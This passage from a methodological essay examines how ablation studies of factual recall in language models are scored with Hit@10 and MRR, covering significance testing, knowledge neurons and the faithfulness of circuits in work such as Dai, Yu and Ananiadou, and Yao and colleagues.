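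The range of MRR already given for a Hit@10 of 0.80 follows from a general rule. Let H be the value of Hit@10. A target in the top ten contributes between 1/10 and 1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks. A target outside it contributes at most 1/11, and almost nothing if it is far down a long list. Taking the lowest and highest contributions in turn gives

H/10 ≤ MRR ≤ H + (1 − H)/11

Turned around, the same inequalities give the range of Hit@10 for a known MRR, here called M:

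(11M − 1)/10 ≤ H ≤ 10M

with H also limited to values between 0 and 1. The upper limit excludes nothing unless MRR is below 0.1.

Under these limits, Yu and Ananiadou's MRR of 0.312 for the ablated Llama-7B is compatible with any Hit@10 from about 0.24 to 1. At the lower end, 24% of the targets would be at rank 1 and the other 76% at rank 11. At the upper end, every target would still be in the top ten, typically around rank 3. Every target began in the top ten, so the ablation may have pushed out three quarters of them or none, and the published MRR isn't enough to tell which.

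### Whether reciprocal ranks may be averaged

Search researchers disagree about whether MRR is a legitimate statistic. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, put it first on a list of ten things not to do. His main objection is that reciprocal rank is not an interval scale, on which equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. The reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 from rank 1 to rank 2 and by another 0.5 from rank 2 to an infinitely low rank, and Fuhr does not accept that these are equal losses. He concludes that reciprocal ranks only indicate order, so one may take their median but not their mean.

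In Fuhr's example, one system places the right result at ranks 1, 2 and 4 for three queries, while another always places it at rank 2. The first has the higher MRR (0.58 against 0.50) but the worse average rank (2.33 against 2). Fuhr recommends the average rank because it corresponds directly to the number of results a user has to look through.

On the five facts above, Fuhr's measure would show an improvement, whereas MRR shows a decline. The mean rank improves from 9 to 5.8, entirely because one target climbed 21 places. A few distant targets can dominate a mean rank, as they did in the WordNet results. The median, which goes from 4 to 5 in the example, avoids that problem, but Fuhr notes that it would produce ties between systems in most cases.

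According to Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Tetsuya Sakai replied in 2020, doubting that reciprocal rank could be ruled out as an interval scale. A user might well find a drop from first to second place as bad as a drop from second place to no result at all. Whether users do is an empirical question, and Sakai pointed to experiments in which people compared two pages of search results side by side.

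Moffat illustrates the argument with professors' salaries. Academic titles only have an order, so nobody can average a junior professor and a full professor. But if the titles carry weekly salaries of $700, $750, $850 and $1,000, anyone can average the salaries, even though the steps between them are uneven. Similarly, if users would pay one cent for a page with the right result in first place, half a cent if it is second and a third of a cent if it is third, MRR is the average payment per query in cents. Moffat therefore argues that converting ranks to numbers requires a reason outside the mathematics, but not equal steps. He adds that evenly spaced scores would make a drop from rank 99 to 100 as serious as one from 1 to 2, which he finds implausible for search.

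Moffat's opponents rejected the analogy. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023), Moffat reports that Nicola Ferro, who has written several papers on the question with Fuhr, holds that even the professors' salaries can't be averaged if those four levels are the only ones available. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) objects that Moffat reduced an investigation of the foundations of measurement to a list of forbidden metrics. Moffat also describes guidelines sent to senior reviewers for a 2023 search conference, which stated that reciprocal rank is hard to interpret as an interval scale and that averaging requires one.

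Moffat's defence seems right for search, but it does not automatically apply to factual recall. It assumes a user who reads down a ranked list, and GPT-2's output is not used that way. If the model always outputs its top token, having "French" at rank 2 is no more useful than having it at rank 200. If the model samples its output, the chance of getting "French" depends on the token's probability, which its rank does not determine. An ablation study that uses MRR therefore needs another reason to value second place at half of first. Without one, MRR is a convenient summary that gives most weight to the top of the list, and a fall from 0.361 to 0.201 does not mean that the model lost 44% of any particular ability.

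Fuhr separately objects to percentages of this kind because the mean score can rise even when the average percentage change per query is negative. Suppose one system scores 0.20 and 0.50 on two queries and another scores 0.18 and 0.54. The second system's mean is about 3% higher, but it scores 10% lower on the first query and 8% higher on the second, an average change of −1%. Fuhr recommends reporting the absolute difference in means instead.

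Hit@10 avoids the scale problem because it is a simple proportion, but its cut-off at ten is arbitrary.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is usually a small sample of the facts the experimenter cares about. With 20 facts, one target crossing the line moves Hit@10 by 0.05. If the facts are independent, the standard error of Hit@10 is

√(H(1 − H)/n)

which is 0.11 for 20 facts and a Hit@10 of 0.5. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.28 to 0.72. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the corresponding figure for 164 questions as 4 percentage points. For MRR, the standard error is the standard deviation of the reciprocal ranks divided by √n. For the five facts before ablation it is 0.22, which is nearly half of the MRR itself. Fuhr's minimum rule for printing results is that one observation more or less should change only the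 last digit, so a Hit@10 of 0.6500 from 20 facts has two digits too many.

These errors describe each score separately. The change after an ablation can be measured more precisely, because the same facts appear in both runs. Some facts are easy for the model and others hard, and that variation largely cancels when one subtracts each fact's score before ablation from its score afterwards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from these differences whenever two models answer the same questions. If d_i is the difference for fact i and SD is the standard deviation,

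standard error of the change = SD of the d_i / √n

When both runs have the same standard error and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. The scores of an intact model and the same model without a few heads will often be more closely correlated than that. For the five facts, treating the runs as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.23 for the change in MRR, and pairing them gives 0.15.

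In a paired comparison of Hit@10, the only informative facts are those whose target entered or left the top ten. For example, 20 facts might include 14 hits before ablation and 9 afterwards, because six targets left the top ten and one entered it. If the ablation had no tendency either way, each of these seven changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to one would then be 0.125. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The fall of 0.25 in Hit@10 is therefore well short of significance at the customary threshold of 0.05, although it may look large. With 20 facts, the smallest significant fall is 0.30, when six targets leave and none enters (p = 0.03).

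The coin-toss comparison doesn't work when the experimenter has kept only facts whose targets start in the top ten, as Yu and Ananiadou did. No target can enter the top ten, so every crossing is a loss, and almost any large enough disturbance will look significant. A random ablation like Li and Subramani's is then the better baseline, with the losses from the two ablations compared fact by fact.

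The same test works on the ranks if one counts how many targets fell and how many rose. The test uses only the order of the ranks, so Fuhr's objection does not apply. Four of the five targets in the example fell and one rose, which gives p = 0.375. But a fall from 1 to 2 counts the same as a fall from 50 to 500.

MRR has no equally simple exact test, so researchers often use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing repeatedly from the facts at hand:

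1. Draw n facts at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Compute MRR before and after ablation on that same draw, and record the change.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded changes. If it excludes zero, the change is significant at the 0.05 level.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) follows this procedure with 1,000 draws and applies each draw to every method under comparison. Using a separate draw for each run would lose the advantage of pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares two models on 500 questions. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference between them, while a paired bootstrap gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors.

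A bootstrap draws five facts with replacement from the original five, which gives 3,125 possible draws, counting order. MRR stays the same or rises in 136 of them, or 4.4%. Since that is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval for the change includes zero, even though the measured MRR fell from 0.479 to 0.249. A bootstrap on so few facts is unreliable anyway, because every draw comes from the same five.

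Facts are often not independent. The three facts about Belgium's languages share one prompt and one ranking, so a single change in the logits can move all three targets. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all wordings of a question together by drawing whole questions instead of single wordings. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) does the same for questions that share a passage, using 10,000 paired draws. In a test of factual recall, the group might be all facts with the same prompt or the same subject. Ignoring the groups generally makes the interval too narrow. Results from resample ablation also vary with the choice of replacement prompt, and using one replacement per fact does not show by how much.

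Testing many components can produce false positives. GPT2-large has 720 attention heads. If an experimenter ablates each one separately and tests at the 0.05 level, about 36 will appear to matter even if none does. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Fuhr describes it as conservative. With 720 tests the threshold becomes 0.00007, and with 20 facts at least 15 targets would have to leave the top ten, with none entering, before Hit@10 could identify a head. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict, across 48 comparisons. Another option is to choose the heads on one set of facts and test only those heads on a second set.

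A small test can miss a large effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. To claim no effect, the experimenter has to decide in advance what size of change is negligible, say 0.02 in MRR, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests of this kind. With 20 facts, a limit of 0.02 in Hit@10 would be pointless, because the smallest possible nonzero change is 0.05.

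## The view that a fall in rank shows where a fact is stored

The most direct interpretation of a statistically significant fall in Hit@10 or MRR is that the ablated components store the fact. Those who hold this view argue that if removing a few chosen components sharply lowers the rank of "French", and removing the same number of random ones does not, then the chosen components must contain something required to produce this answer that the rest of the model lacks. They take that something to be the fact itself.

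### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its present form. Following an earlier proposal by Geva and colleagues, the paper treats each MLP layer as a memory. A neuron activates when the residual stream matches its input vector, which works like a key, and its output vector works like the stored value. If this is right, ablating a few neurons should delete an entry from the memory.

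To find the entry for a fact, they gave BERT a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored the MLP neurons at the gap. The score tracks the probability P of the right answer as a neuron's coefficient w rises from 0 to its actual value w̄ in 20 steps:

attribution = (w̄/20) Σ P′(k·w̄/20), with k running from 1 to 20

Here P′ is the slope of P with respect to w. They scored neurons this way for several wordings of each fact, kept those with at least a fifth of the top score, then discarded any that did not recur across most of the wordings. This last step should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word.

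Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That average is partly a result of how Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold for each relation until the average lay between two and five. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen instead for their large coefficients lowered the probability by 1.5%.

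The fall of 29% is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding up the slope over the whole range gives approximately P(w̄) − P(0), the amount the probability falls when that neuron alone is set to zero. The method therefore picks the neurons whose removal lowers the probability most, and the test then removes them. Some fall was nearly certain, and it could have happened without changing any ranks.

Two other experiments by Dai and colleagues depend less on the selection. In sentences collected from the web, a fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both subject and object, but only 0.019 when it mentioned the subject alone. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none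 when they edited random neurons instead. So the neurons respond to something close to the fact and influence the answer. But about two thirds of the edits failed, which would be surprising if these four or so neurons held the whole fact. In a small test on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found that zeroing neurons chosen by Dai and colleagues' method raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average.

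### Measuring the damage in ranks

Dai and colleagues measured probabilities, but Yu and Ananiadou made the same kind of argument with MRR in a 2023 preprint that appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2024. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, both of which are now old and small models. The sentences came from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, and their answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months.

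Their score for a neuron is the increase in the log probability of the target token w when the neuron's contribution v joins the stream x:

importance(v) = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

Both probabilities come from applying the output matrix to the stream at that layer, so the method does not need a separate run for each neuron. With logs, a neuron that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03 scores 0.41, while one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.51 scores only 0.02, although the plain increase is the same. In most sentences the probability stays low until the last layers, so a score based on the plain increase gives higher scores to neurons that act late.

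In Llama-7B, the plain increase selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, whereas the log version also selected neurons from layer 17 onwards. Removing either set of ten neurons did similar damage, with MRR falling to 0.345 for the plain increase and 0.312 for the log version. Yu and Ananiadou preferred the log version because its fall was slightly larger, but the two falls are nearly equal and the neurons come from rather different ranges of layers, so the falls don't establish which layers hold the facts.

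They then ablated larger sets that also included attention heads and the neurons inside them (the individual output vectors that make up a head's contribution).

| Ablated components | Fall in MRR, GPT2-large | Fall in MRR, Llama-7B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten MLP neurons | 44% (0.361 to 0.201) | 43% (0.551 to 0.312) | under 1% for ten with long output vectors |
| Top 1% of attention heads | 44.5% | 32.8% | 7.1% and 3.8% on unrelated kinds of answer |
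| 200 attention and 100 MLP neurons | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.22% for random neurons |
| 1,000 query neurons | 92% | 87% | 0.8% for random neurons |

The text of the paper's appendix gives lower figures for the 300 neurons (91.1% and 88.4%), but the breakdown by answer type beside them matches the higher figures.

A fall of 96.3% from 0.361 would leave GPT2-large with an MRR of about 0.013. Hit@10 can be at most ten times MRR, so at most about 13% of the answers can have stayed in the top ten. An MRR this low shows that most answers left the top ten, which the result for ten neurons could not show.

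The test of the heads has the best comparison of the four, because Yu and Ananiadou ablated the same heads on facts of other kinds. The top 1% is only seven heads in GPT2-large and ten in Llama-7B. Ablating the heads chosen for languages reduced recall of colours and months far less than recall of languages, so these heads are not simply important to the model as a whole. But languages, capitals and countries depended on largely the same heads. In Llama-7B, ablating the heads chosen for one of these kinds sometimes reduced recall of another kind more than ablating the heads chosen for that other kind. The heads' contribution is shared by geographical answers in general, so the result does not show that a particular head stores the fact that people in France speak French.

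Yu and Ananiadou chose the 300 neurons separately for each sentence, which seems to bring the view closer to individual facts. They stress how few neurons it takes to ruin a prediction, but their importance scores are less concentrated than this implies. For language answers in Llama-7B, the MLP neurons that support the right answer have a combined score of 77.4. The negative scores of other neurons nearly cancel this, leaving a net total of 2.5. The top 100 neurons contribute 6.4, which is more than the net total but only about 8% of the support for the answer. The scores add up only approximately, but they suggest that ablating 100 neurons removes a small net advantage and leaves most of the supporting contributions in place.

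The 1,000 query neurons raise a different difficulty. They lie mostly in the early and middle layers, and Yu and Ananiadou found them by looking for neurons whose output vectors best match the input vectors of the later neurons that promote the answer. Most query neurons do not directly promote the answer. One in the first layer of GPT2-large mainly promotes tokens such as "Lion", "Bull" and "Gladiator". Yet ablating the query neurons lowers MRR almost as much as ablating the 300 that promote the answer directly. If a fall in rank were enough to show where a fact is stored, both groups would store it. Yu and Ananiadou separate "query" from "value" neurons by what their output vectors contain, rather than by the effect of ablating them.

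### What the selection rule undermines

Yu and Ananiadou selected only sentences with the answer already in the top ten, so ablation could not raise Hit@10, and a fall would be poor evidence without a comparison. This problem mostly doesn't affect their argument, because they reported MRR, which could rise as well as fall. Their comparisons between chosen and random neurons are also fair in this respect, since both ablations start from the same sentences and ranks.

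The rule limits which facts the results apply to. A fact whose answer ranked 40th was left out of the test, and the model may handle such facts differently. The results therefore do not support claims about factual knowledge in general.

Yu and Ananiadou also selected only sentences in which the right answer ranked above all other words of its kind. "French" could rank fourth, but only behind words that are not languages, so every language question would have had an MRR of 1 before ablation if only languages were ranked. If the ten neurons support language names in general, removing them could push the whole group below words like "the", and MRR over the full vocabulary would drop even though "French" still ranked above "Dutch" and "German". Some of the neurons do seem to support a whole group of words. One that Yu and Ananiadou list for GPT2-large favours Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland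 and several other countries. Ranking each answer only against words of its kind, before and after ablation, would show how much of the fall reflects the loss of that particular answer.

The more serious problem is that they chose the neurons afresh for each sentence, using the right answer to score them. This makes a fall in rank likely however the model stores the fact. Suppose that each of the 184,320 MLP neurons in GPT2-large adds a random amount to the logit of "French", drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Removing 100 neurons at random would typically shift the logit by about 0.1 in either direction, but removing the 100 with the largest positive contributions would lower it by about 3.5. Removing the chosen neurons would severely damage recall, while removing random ones would barely affect it, even though the model doesn't store the fact in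 any particular group of neurons.

The experiment still shows that the score finds neurons that matter for the sentence at hand, which was its main purpose, and that it does so better than the alternatives Yu and Ananiadou tried. But the large gap between chosen and random neurons does not show on its own that the fact is concentrated in the chosen ones. For that, the same neurons would also have to matter on new prompts. Yu and Ananiadou counted the promoting neurons that ranked among the top 300 in more than half the sentences of a given kind. These made up 27.6% of the 300 on average in GPT2-large and 14.1% in Llama-7B. For languages in Llama-7B, there were only 13. The rest of each set varied from sentence to sentence.

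Comparing against more strictly chosen random neurons does not solve the problem either. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone neurons", a small number of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse on tasks of all sorts. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same type of module did far less harm, as did removing neurons with large weights. This comparison is stricter than the one used for Yu and Ananiadou's 300 neurons, but it does not show that keystone neurons store a particular fact, such as the official language of France. To connect a component with a fact, an experimenter has to show that other facts survive the ablation.

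### Testing the neurons on new prompts

Later experiments have avoided choosing components and testing them on the same sentence. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies 3,000 neurons for a relation from one set of facts, then switches them off and tests the model on other facts with the same relation. The two sets have no entities in common, so the neurons could not have been selected for their link to the test answers. Accuracy fell, and the baseline was a random set of 3,000 neurons. The paper concludes that relation-specific neurons exist. But the ablation made the model fail on only some of a relation's facts, and on more of them as the ablated set grew. This fits a component that helps the model recall official languages in general better than one that stores a list of countries and their languages.

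Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons devoted to a subject, such as Barack Obama. They ran prompts like "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded each MLP neuron's activation z at the end of the name, measured in standard deviations from its average on ordinary prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

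stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

which is high for a neuron that responds strongly and consistently to the name. The right answers to the test questions play no part in this ranking, so the difficulty with Yu and Ananiadou's selection does not arise.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the top-ranked neuron selectively damaged recall for 131 of 200 well-known subjects. For Obama, a normalized recall score fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. However, Yona and colleagues used a stronger intervention than zeroing. They multiplied the neuron's coefficient by −3, which removes its usual contribution and adds three times its opposite. The damage may come partly from the false information that Li and Janson call spoofing, as well as from the loss of true information.

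Their other experiment did not use ablation. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave the model an average of many subjects at that position, and switched on the Obama neuron there. On 109 questions the model could answer when given the real name, this put a correct first token in the top five 63.3% of the time. With another subject's neuron, or with the average alone, the figure was 1.8%. Choosing the strength of the intervention separately for each subject probably inflates the 63.3% somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

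This is much better evidence of a link between a neuron and particular facts than a fall in MRR after removing the largest contributors, but it supports a different claim. One neuron works for questions about Obama's wife and about his other attributes, so it seems to identify the person for later layers. His wife's name and his birthplace must come from elsewhere, so Yona and colleagues call these neurons access points. Nearly all of them (99%) lie in the first six of the model's 28 layers, whereas Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons near the top of BERT, and the layers Yu and Ananiadou found most important are all deep. The models differ, but the methods also target different things. Yona and colleagues' method locates the subject's identity, which appears early, while the other two locate the answer, which appears near the end. Yona and colleagues also found weaker effects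 in the six other models they tried, so even the early neurons may not be a general feature of language models.

### Learned features in place of neurons

Single neurons may also be the wrong unit for locating facts. A neuron often activates for several unrelated facts, and a fact may depend on a combination of neurons that each contribute a little. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, therefore replaced neurons with features. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary with more entries than the vector has dimensions. Each direction is a feature and is meant to correspond to one recognizable thing.

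Features do not exist as separate parts of the model, so ablating one takes several steps. Chen and colleagues converted the vector into features, set the target features to zero, rebuilt the vector from the remaining ones and put it back into the model. They then measured the relative fall in the right answer's probability:

fall = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

In Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, ablating the most active features caused a fall of about 0.85, roughly 1.9 times the fall from ablating knowledge neurons. Ablating one feature caused a fall of about 0.6, three times the fall from ablating one neuron. Chen and colleagues selected the features by how active they were, without using their effect on the answer, so their selection method did not build in a large fall the way Yu and Ananiadou's did.

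Part of the fall may come from rebuilding the vector, however. An autoencoder reproduces a vector only approximately, and the "after" run uses the rebuilt vector while the "before" run uses the original. The right baseline would be a run that uses the rebuilt vector with nothing removed. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the falls of 0.85 and 0.6 comes from reconstruction error, which ablating a neuron does not introduce.

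The position of the features matters even more for the question of storage, because the strongest effects came from features of the residual stream after an MLP layer, where the stream contains the contributions of every layer so far. Removing a "French" feature there would damage the answer whichever component had added it, even an attention head ten layers earlier. Such an ablation can show that the information is present in the stream at a given layer, but it doesn't show which weights supplied it. Chen and colleagues also measured features of the MLP activations, which are tied more closely to a particular location, and these had a somewhat smaller effect.

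Chen and colleagues' erasure experiment tests the weights more directly. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and tried to delete them by zeroing weights in the MLP layers. One version zeroed the weights of knowledge neurons, and the other used features to choose individual weights.

| After erasure | Guided by neurons | Guided by features |
|---|---|---|
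| Original question now fails | about 65% | about 80% |
| Reworded question now fails | about 25% | about 70% |
| Unrelated question still answered correctly | about 20% | about 70% |

The neuron results count against the simple form of the storage view. Three quarters of the reworded questions still brought out the private fact, while only a fifth of unrelated questions still got a correct answer. An experimenter who tested only the original wording would have reported a successful deletion. The feature results are considerably better on both measures and suggest that a combination of weights can be fairly specific to a fact even if whole neurons are not.

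Chen and colleagues do not report ranks for either experiment, so it is unclear how far the answers fell in the model's list.

### Recall and reasoning

The studies so far compare one fact, relation or subject with another. A broader version of the argument concerns whether recall as a whole depends on different components from other abilities. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models through Layer-wise Attention and Activation Analysis*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with reasoning tasks, including puzzles in which the model must work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from examples. They looked for layers, heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of task than the other, then disabled each group in turn.

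| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

The design is good because it can distinguish task-specific components from keystone neurons, which would harm both columns if disabled. Here, disabling each task's group of components mainly affects that task, and disabling the random group has little effect on either. If the result holds up, recall does not simply use the same components as everything else.

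This falls well short of locating a fact, though. Fartale and colleagues classified 15 of the model's 28 layers and 239 attention heads, about 30% of all heads, as specialized for recall. The recall questions also differ from the puzzles in length, format and the kind of answer expected, so some of these components may process short questions rather than recall facts. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the experiments use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

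The test was also small. It used 30 recall prompts, so a fall of 15 percentage points is only four or five questions. The control's fall of 2% is less than one question, so the figures are presumably averages over several runs. If a single run lost five answers and gained none, the paired test for a change in hits would give p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fartale and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the lost answers fell just behind a competitor or far down the ranking.

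## The view that a circuit which keeps the answer in the top ten holds the knowledge

The experiments so far ablated only a few components. Researchers can also keep a small circuit and ablate everything else. If the circuit alone still ranks "French" in the top ten, they take this as evidence that it contains the knowledge behind the answer.

The two experiments test different properties. A circuit is necessary if the model loses the answer without it, and sufficient if it produces the answer with everything else ablated. Neither property implies the other. If a model had two separate routes to "French", each would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. The last few components on a single long route could be necessary and still produce nothing useful alone. Yao and colleagues call their test of sufficiency "completeness", but other papers use that word for the test of necessity.

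### Building a circuit edge by edge

Yao and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that takes input from it. Each component's input is a sum of terms, one from each earlier node. Zero-ablating an edge removes one of those terms from one component's input, while every other component still receives it.

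To find a circuit for a fact with subject s, relation r and object o, they go through the edges in a fixed order that follows the structure of the graph:

1. Zero-ablate one edge and run the model.
2. Compute S(e) = log p(o | s, r) − log p_e(o | s, r), where p is the target's probability with the edge and p_e its probability without it.
3. If S(e) is below a threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
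4. Move on to the next edge.

Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. At 0.01, an edge is kept only if removing it lowers the target's probability by at least about 1%. An edge whose removal raises that probability has a negative score, so the procedure always deletes it. The score as first published had a sign error that would have put almost every edge far above the threshold. They corrected the sign in the NeurIPS version but left the mistaken divisor in the Hit@10 formula.

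The main test uses one circuit per relation. Yao and colleagues built each circuit from a validation set of facts, then ran it alone on a test set of other facts with the same relation. They kept a validation fact only if the whole model ranked the target in its top ten, so the model's Hit@10 on these facts is 1.00 almost by definition, except for adjective antonyms, where it is an unexplained 0.80. The table gives Hit@10 for GPT2-medium.

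| Relation | Edges in circuit | Circuit, validation facts | Model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and antonym | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| First letter of a word | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Last letter of a word | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Object and broader category | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Work location | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
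| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark and country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country and language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person and native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Name and religion | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Occupation and age | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Occupation and gender | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Name and birthplace | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
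| **Mean** | | **0.73** | **0.44** | **0.47** |

As Yao and colleagues describe the graph, GPT2-medium has about 81,000 edges, and even the largest circuit contains less than 1% of them (the paper says "less than 10%"). The claim that a circuit keeps over 70% of the original performance is based on the validation facts, where the circuits average a Hit@10 of 0.73 and the whole model 0.98. But those facts were used to construct the circuits, so the test facts are better evidence.

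On the test facts, the circuit and the model have similar average scores, but their scores on individual relations are often further apart. The circuit scores higher than the model on five relations, lower on four and the same on five. Without country languages, the circuit's average would be slightly lower than the model's instead of higher. Some of the ties are also uninformative. For capital cities, the whole model never ranks the right city in its top ten, so the circuit has nothing to preserve. For the relation between occupation and age, both scores are perfect, but there are very few possible answers.

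The NeurIPS version adds a comparison with random circuits of the same size, which scored 0.00 on every relation. This rules out the possibility that any connected set of a few hundred edges would work as well. The comparison is still easy to beat, because deleting more than 99% of the edges at random probably leaves a model that can't produce sensible text. A harder comparison would run the circuit for one relation on the facts of another.

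There is reason to expect some circuits to pass that test too. Yao and colleagues found the same attention head in their circuits for a city's country, a person's birthplace and a country's language. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) measured this kind of sharing in GPT-2 Large, using a separate circuit for each of 200 facts. For every pair of circuits, it divided the number of shared components by the total number of distinct components in the two. The overlap was much greater than for random sets of the same sizes. A large part of the circuit for any one fact therefore seems to consist of components that the model also uses for other facts.

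### Whether removing noise explains the higher scores

Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits that outperform the whole model on test facts contain the relevant knowledge, and that noise from other components lowers the whole model's performance. If so, a circuit might show what knowledge a model contains better than the model's own output does.

The method of building the circuits makes some improvement likely in any case, because it deletes every edge whose removal helps the target. This removes whatever opposed the right answers on the validation facts before the test begins. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case from a grammatical task. By its measure, a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m separated the two possible continuations about three and a half times as strongly as the whole model did.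 This ratio moved unevenly towards 1 as the circuit grew, so a circuit can outscore its model simply because it is incomplete.

A better Hit@10 after ablation doesn't show that the removed parts were noise. A component that makes "French" less likely after "The official language of France is" might be there because text often continues with "the" or "not". If so, deleting it would improve Hit@10 but make the model worse at predicting text. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses a stricter standard, looking for the part of a model whose output distribution over all tokens is closest to the full model's. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. By that standard, ranking "French" higher than the full model does makes a circuit a poorer match.

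Sampling error may also account for some of the changes. The fruit scores of 0.93 and 0.13 fit 14 and 2 hits out of 15 facts, and no smaller test set gives both figures. If there were 15 facts, this fall is significant even after correcting for testing 14 relations. The rise for country languages is less certain. Its scores fit 2 and 9 hits out of 12 if Yao and colleagues truncated the scores instead of rounding them, and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.016, above the corrected threshold of about 0.004.

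Another possible explanation is that the circuits favour a relation's usual answers. Yao and colleagues ablated two heads that help to produce "French". When they removed a mover head, which carries information from the position of "France", "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more probable. When they removed a relation head, which responds to words like "language", the model shifted towards "a" and "that". A circuit that kept the relation information but lost most of the information about the country could rank the same common languages first on every prompt. If its top ten always included French, Portuguese and Arabic, it would score a hit for France, Brazil and Egypt without distinguishing between the countries.

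Three of the five relations that improved have languages or countries as answers, so a short list of common answers would cover many of their facts. Antonyms fit this explanation less well, since most adjectives have their own opposite. One could measure the effect directly by replacing the country's name with a neutral word and counting the hits that remain.

The cut-off at ten adds to the uncertainty. Under the limits derived earlier, a Hit@10 of 0.16 allows an MRR as high as 0.24, and a Hit@10 of 0.75 allows one as low as 0.075. MRR for country languages could therefore have fallen by two-thirds while Hit@10 rose almost fivefold. This would happen if the model ranked the correct language first for a few countries and just outside the top ten for the rest, while the circuit ranked it tenth for most countries. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but the published scores do not exclude it.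 The scores could come from a circuit that recalls languages better than the model or from one that only guesses among common languages.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The circuit's score also depends on what replaces the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score compares the lead of the right name over the wrong one in the circuit and in the whole model:

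recovered = 100 × (lead in circuit / lead in whole model)

The researchers who discovered the circuit reported a score of 87%. They ablated whole components outside the circuit, replaced their outputs with averages and treated each position in the sentence separately. Miller and colleagues varied these choices one by one. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and when positions were also treated separately, the median was well over 100%. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating every position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

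The average also hid how widely the scores varied between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues found similar problems in other circuits, including one that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

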